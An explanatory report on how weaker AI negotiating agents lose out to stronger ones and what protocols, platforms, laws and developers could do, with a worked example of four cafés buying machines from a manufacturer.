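Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, is a standard for messages between different firms' agents. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) lists 1.0.1 as the stable version in November 2026, with 1.1 close to release. An agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its skills and how to contact it. Another agent, called the client, reads the card and sends a message containing text, a file or structured data. The first agent can answer at once or open a task, which moves through defined states such as "working", "completed" or "rejected".

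A buyer's agent and a supplier's agent can exchange offers this way, but A2A has no rule about who makes the next offer, how many offers each side gets or how long an offer stays open. The client can end the talks by cancelling the task, and the other agent can end them by rejecting it. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* warns that without such rules, whatever habits today's models have will become standard practice.

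The standard also doesn't let either agent see the other's model, memory or plans (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). That helps a weak agent keep its limit price private, provided it doesn't reveal the price in a message. But a principal can't tell from the card whether the other side has sent a much stronger negotiator.

The card also doesn't reliably show who is behind an agent. Publishers can sign their cards digitally, and a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, which now looks after A2A, calls an unsigned card "a suggestion". Even a signed card identifies only the publisher. In the foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, a team at the cloud data company Eon reports that A2A doesn't carry the identity of the person asking, or enough about where an answer came from for someone else to check it. Many publishers also don't follow the standard. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API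 Economy* graded the cards of 421 providers and found that 258 conformed to version 1.0.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data, such as a shop's catalogue. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software kits. The July 2026 version made the core of the protocol stateless, so it handles each request separately rather than as part of a session. That suits a catalogue search better than a negotiation, where each move depends on the last offer. Software that bargains over MCP would have to keep its own record of the negotiation, perhaps with the extension for long-running work that Model Context Protocol (2026) lists among the changes.

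Extensions are probably the best way to add a bargaining procedure to MCP or A2A. PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* explains that each MCP extension can now have its own maintainers and version numbers, and that two programs exchange information about which extensions they support. A2A also allows extensions. A trade association could therefore publish bargaining rules without changing either core standard, but a supplier's agent could just as easily not support them.

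Payment standards apply later, when the agent pays. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from September 2025, has the buyer digitally sign a mandate that records what the agent may buy. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe launched in the same month, passes an order and payment details from a chatbot to a merchant. Google and several retailers followed in January 2026 with the Universal Commerce Protocol, which covers a purchase from finding a product to after-sales service. At launch, all three used the merchant's quoted price.

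They do offer one protection that bargaining standards lack, a spending cap. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, describes a card wallet for agents in which the user sets a maximum amount. Such a cap would have stopped the agent that overpaid for an iPhone. But it doesn't protect sellers, and it can backfire if the agent knows the figure, as generous budgets did in the consumer experiment.

### Four cafés and a manufacturer

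The following protocol is an illustration. Researchers have tried some of its parts separately, others are untested, and nobody has tried the whole.

Suppose a manufacturer can make coffee machines for 40 each. Four cafés each want one and will pay at most 100, 90, 80 and 70, so the total surplus is 180. The manufacturer has a strong agent and the cafés have weaker ones. If each café bargains separately and gets only a sixth of the surplus from its own sale, the cafés gain 30 in total and the manufacturer gains 150.

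Now suppose they use a platform that follows ten steps. In A2A terms, all five agents are clients of the platform's agent, which opens a separate task for each and groups the tasks into one conversation.

The platform first checks who controls each firm and gives each owner one vote. Each party then privately tells a checker its limit price. The checker uses this figure only to warn a principal who is about to sign a losing deal, and the principal can override the warning. It doesn't use the figure to set the price or show it to the mediator, so a café gains nothing by giving a false limit.

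Next, the cafés' agents get a private caucus channel, where they agree on a joint opening bid without discussing their limits. This makes it harder for the manufacturer to charge them different prices for the same machine, but it gives them little leverage, because the manufacturer can supply all four and would lose each sale separately. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Candelon, Andres and Manchon, 2026) describes a test, published in December 2025, in which 437 volunteers bought the same groceries through the delivery service Instacart. At one shop, a dozen eggs cost from $3.99 to $4.79 depending on the shopper, a difference no shopper could have noticed alone. Instacart said the price tests were limited and random, and soon ended them.

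Both sides then submit sealed first offers, which the platform opens together. The manufacturer asks for 85 and the cafés bid 50.

A mediator asks each side in confidence what matters to it besides price. It learns that delivering all the machines in one trip would save the manufacturer 8 per machine and cost each café 2 in waiting time. It drafts a contract with a single delivery and a price of 60, based on published prices for similar machines.

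Each side may add one proposal, and the platform must put both to a vote before the draft. The manufacturer proposes a price of 75. The cafés propose adding two years of repairs and raising the price to 66. The repairs are worth 9 to each café and would cost the manufacturer 3 per machine.

The platform then imposes a one-day pause, during which nobody can withdraw or change an offer. The owners can read the proposals or look for another machine. A2A already has a state for this, "input required", in which a task waits until the client responds.

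In the ballot, each café votes for itself and only an explicit yes counts. One café's refusal doesn't stop the others from buying. But no contract may restrict what the manufacturer sells to a café that stays out. Otherwise, three cafés could get priority on supplies and leave the fourth with a worse fallback than before.

The cafés reject the price of 75 because they know they can have the draft at 60. The proposal with repairs passes because it leaves each café 3 better off than the draft and earns the manufacturer 3 more per machine. In this setup, the guaranteed vote lets the parties find gains the mediator missed, but it can't improve the cafés' share much because the manufacturer will refuse anything worse for it than the draft.

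The check for losing deals comes after the ballot. If the fourth café's agent had voted for 75 by mistake, its owner would have received a warning, because the machine is worth only 68 to that café after the wait for delivery. Finally, the platform opens the log so that each principal can read every proposal and everything its own agent wrote. Only the cafés can read the caucus channel.

| Step | Harm it addresses | Main cost | Tried with AI agents? |
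|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Harmful exclusion by false voters | Delay for new firms; owners have to identify themselves | Not in negotiations |
| Private limits | Losing deals | One service holds everyone's secrets | Only with limits that researchers supplied |
| Caucus | Small share | More messages; a disloyal member can leak the plan | Only for forming teams |
| Simultaneous first offers | Small share | A badly chosen opening is hard to take back | No |
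| Mediator's draft | Small share | A fee; both sides reveal their priorities | Yes, between copies of one model |
| Guaranteed vote | Small share, by finding missed gains | An extra vote for each proposal | No |
| Pause | Losing deals and small share | A day; sellers may charge for holding an offer open | No |
| Ballot | Harmful exclusion | Buyers who don't respond lose the deal | Yes, between copies of one model |
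| Final check | Losing deals | A wrong limit can delay or stop a good deal | Yes, in games with known scores |
| Log | All three, but only afterwards | Less privacy | Against collusion, not for unequal bargaining |

The cafés end up with a combined gain of 104 and the manufacturer with 124. These figures depend heavily on the mediator. If it had written 80 and nobody had proposed anything better, only two cafés would have bought a machine. Together they would have gained 26, less than all four cafés gained by haggling badly. A platform with limited money for auditing should probably spend most of it on the mediator.

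The full procedure is also far too slow for cheap goods. In Anthropic's first market, where the average item cost about $20, waiting a day and verifying ownership would have been excessive. For sales of that size, a platform could keep only the automatic steps, mainly the check and the log.

Cafés in the same street are competitors, so they may need an exemption from competition law before they can bid together. The checker also holds confidential figures from all of them. In November 2025, the Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage that would bar the company from feeding competitors' current private data into its models. A checker should follow the same rule and never use one café's limit when it advises another.

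### Would a better agent do as well?

Suppose the platform disappears and each café instead gets an agent as capable as the manufacturer's. If each pair splits its surplus evenly, the prices are 70, 65, 60 and 55.

| Café's limit price | Gain with a weak agent | Gain under the protocol | Gain with an equally capable agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.0 | 41 | 30 |
| 90 | 8.3 | 31 | 25 |
| 80 | 6.7 | 21 | 20 |
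| 70 | 5.0 | 11 | 15 |
| All four | 30.0 | 104 | 90 |

With better agents, the cafés get most of what the ten steps would give them, and the agents might also have found the savings on delivery and repairs. The café with the best fallback does better this way than under the protocol, where everyone pays the same price. The biggest advantage may be that no one needs the manufacturer's permission to use a better agent.

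Evidence also suggests that paying for a better model does more than writing tougher instructions. For Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees at six offices traded books through agents, and the company then reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. Some agents were told to be ruthless, while others also tried to make sure everyone got a book they liked. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) reports that the ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Upgrading from Haiku to Opus helped six times as much.

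In the same experiment, each agent chatted with its principal for about five minutes. Its ranking of ten books then agreed with the principal's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic concludes that the market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about the people they represented, not because they traded badly. A stronger model can ask better questions, but it still depends on the principal's answers.

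A better agent also can't give its user a better fallback if talks fail, and it is useless if the other side won't deal with it. Kern (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*, points out that a car dealer controls which prices it discloses and through which channels. Buyers with excellent agents could still be at a disadvantage if dealers withheld that information from the agents.

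There are at least three ways to get better agents to the people who need them. One is for a government or trade association to run a shared public negotiator, free to small firms and consumers, much as legal aid provides lawyers. Michelle Vaccaro, who ran the large negotiation competition described earlier, told the Financial Times that strong models could help people who have never been able to afford a representative, but that the gap will widen if the best agents go mainly to those with the most resources. A public negotiator would address that worry, but a large supplier could practise against it and learn when it gives in, so its operator would have to keep changing it.

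Disclosure is a less demanding measure. Developers could publish how well each model bargains, based on tests in which it plays both buyer and seller, since general rankings are poor predictors of bargaining skill. An A2A card is public, so a rating there would let every supplier see which buyers had weak agents. The rating should instead go to the agent's own principal before the negotiation. Even then, some people will knowingly choose a cheap agent because, as Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue, users weigh decision quality against saved effort.

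The third option is a minimum standard. Colliander notes that Anthropic's researchers compare agents with American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price and pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that agents may need a similar certificate, plus a test of whether they have understood their clients. An examiner could fairly easily fail any model that accepts losing deals, such as a small model that votes without reasoning first. A minimum standard would remove the worst harm at low cost, unless it priced the cheapest agents out of the market and left some people without an agent.

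Requiring a minimum level of agent capability does much less to raise a weaker party's small share of the gains, because the manufacturer can upgrade its agent too. But a posted price keeps working however good the other side's model becomes.

### Platforms and standards bodies

A marketplace can impose rules by making them a condition of entry. The manufacturer in the example would give up 26 of its 150 by accepting the protocol, so it needs a reason to join. It might reach buyers there who don't trade elsewhere, or save the cost of negotiating with each of them. Enforced contracts also protect it against weaker agents that break their promises.

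The protocol could look more attractive to the manufacturer if it expects the cafés to get better agents. If all four cafés upgraded, the manufacturer's gain would fall to 90, or to 114 if the agents also found the savings on delivery and repairs. Both figures are below the 124 it gets under the protocol. A strong party that expects its advantage to shrink therefore has some reason to accept moderate rules while they are on offer.

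Many marketplaces have the opposite interest, because a few large sellers bring in most of their fees. Some also want to keep outside agents away. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet browser can shop on Amazon for its user, and a federal judge blocked Comet from doing so. In August 2026, an appeals court threw out that order, reasoning that "it is the user who 'accesses' Amazon's computers". Candelon, Andres and Manchon note that the underlying case continues. If the reasoning stands, shops will find it harder to shut out a buyer's agent, but it wouldn't require them to bargain with one.

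Standards bodies have a wider reach than any one marketplace. The Agentic AI Foundation now oversees both A2A and MCP, and A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support A2A. It promises neutral governance, meaning that no single vendor controls the standard, but this does not guarantee neutrality between large suppliers and small buyers. The companies it names are cloud providers and makers of business software, whose best customers are large firms. Small buyers would need seats on the bodies that write the bargaining rules, but like small states, they would struggle to find enough people to send.

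### What the law could add

Contract law can already undo some losing deals. In 2024, the UN's trade law commission adopted a model law on automated contracting, which countries can copy into their own law. Under it, a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed it, and an agent's actions normally count as those of whoever uses it. Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic's AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* raises the question of whether the organisation that deploys an agent, the AI provider or the person who wrote its instructions should be liable. The model law settles this only between buyer and seller, and only in countries that adopt it. A café that lost money through a defective agent would still have to dispute liability with the agent's maker.

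The model law also bars one side from relying on something the other side's agent did if the agent's user could not reasonably have expected it and the first side knew or should have known that. If the manufacturer's agent sold a machine for 4 instead of 40, the manufacturer could probably get out of the sale. A café that paid 90 when a better agent would have paid 70 could not get out of its purchase, because a poor price is not surprising.

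Consumer law has a similar gap. Under the EU's rules on unfair contract terms, courts don't assess whether a price is adequate if the contract states it in plain language. Gilbert + Tobin expects that consumer authorities and courts will have to work out what "fair dealing" means when one side's agent is much weaker, but they would have almost no existing law on price to work from.

Legislators may find it easier to require a procedure than a fair price. Since 2019, EU law on the food trade has protected suppliers against buyers with much larger turnovers, for example by banning last-minute cancellations of orders for perishable goods. A law on agents could similarly require large firms to offer small ones a pause, an explicit vote and a readable log. It would use turnover to decide which firms to protect, because turnover is easier to check than the quality of a firm's agent and changes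 less quickly.

### What AI developers could build in

Only a model's developer can influence every negotiation the model takes part in, on any platform. In October 2026, news sites relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had asked law firms how its agents should treat the other side. The Financial Times cited two people familiar with the company's thinking, and Anthropic declined to comment.

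According to Colliander, the company wanted to know how lawyers press a client's case while respecting the need for a reasonable outcome. It had considered having users sign a document, much like a power of attorney, that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. It was also weighing how often an agent should check with its principal, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), adds that Anthropic was studying "negotiation norms" for models that deal with each other. These reports rely on unnamed sources and describe ideas rather than decisions.

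A signed mandate could record the limit price that a checker needs and give a court evidence of what the principal expected. Frequent check-ins would work like the pause in the café example, but they would disrupt people who bought an agent to avoid interruptions.

Lawyers' rules would give weaker parties only limited protection. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer may not lie to the other side about material facts, but statements about the least a client would accept usually don't count as material facts. A lawyer also has no general duty to hold back against an unrepresented opponent who is easy to beat. An AI agent that followed the same rules would not invent a rival offer or lie about the condition of a used car, but it could still open high, wait, and take nearly all the surplus.

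A developer could go further and tell its agents to look after both sides, as some did in the book swap. The principals of strong agents might lose almost nothing under such a rule, because ruthlessness gained so little there. But the rule might also do very little to protect the weaker side, since having the better model mattered six times as much as being ruthless. Colleagues swapping books are also an easy case. A supplier with real money at stake could replace a considerate agent with a different one.
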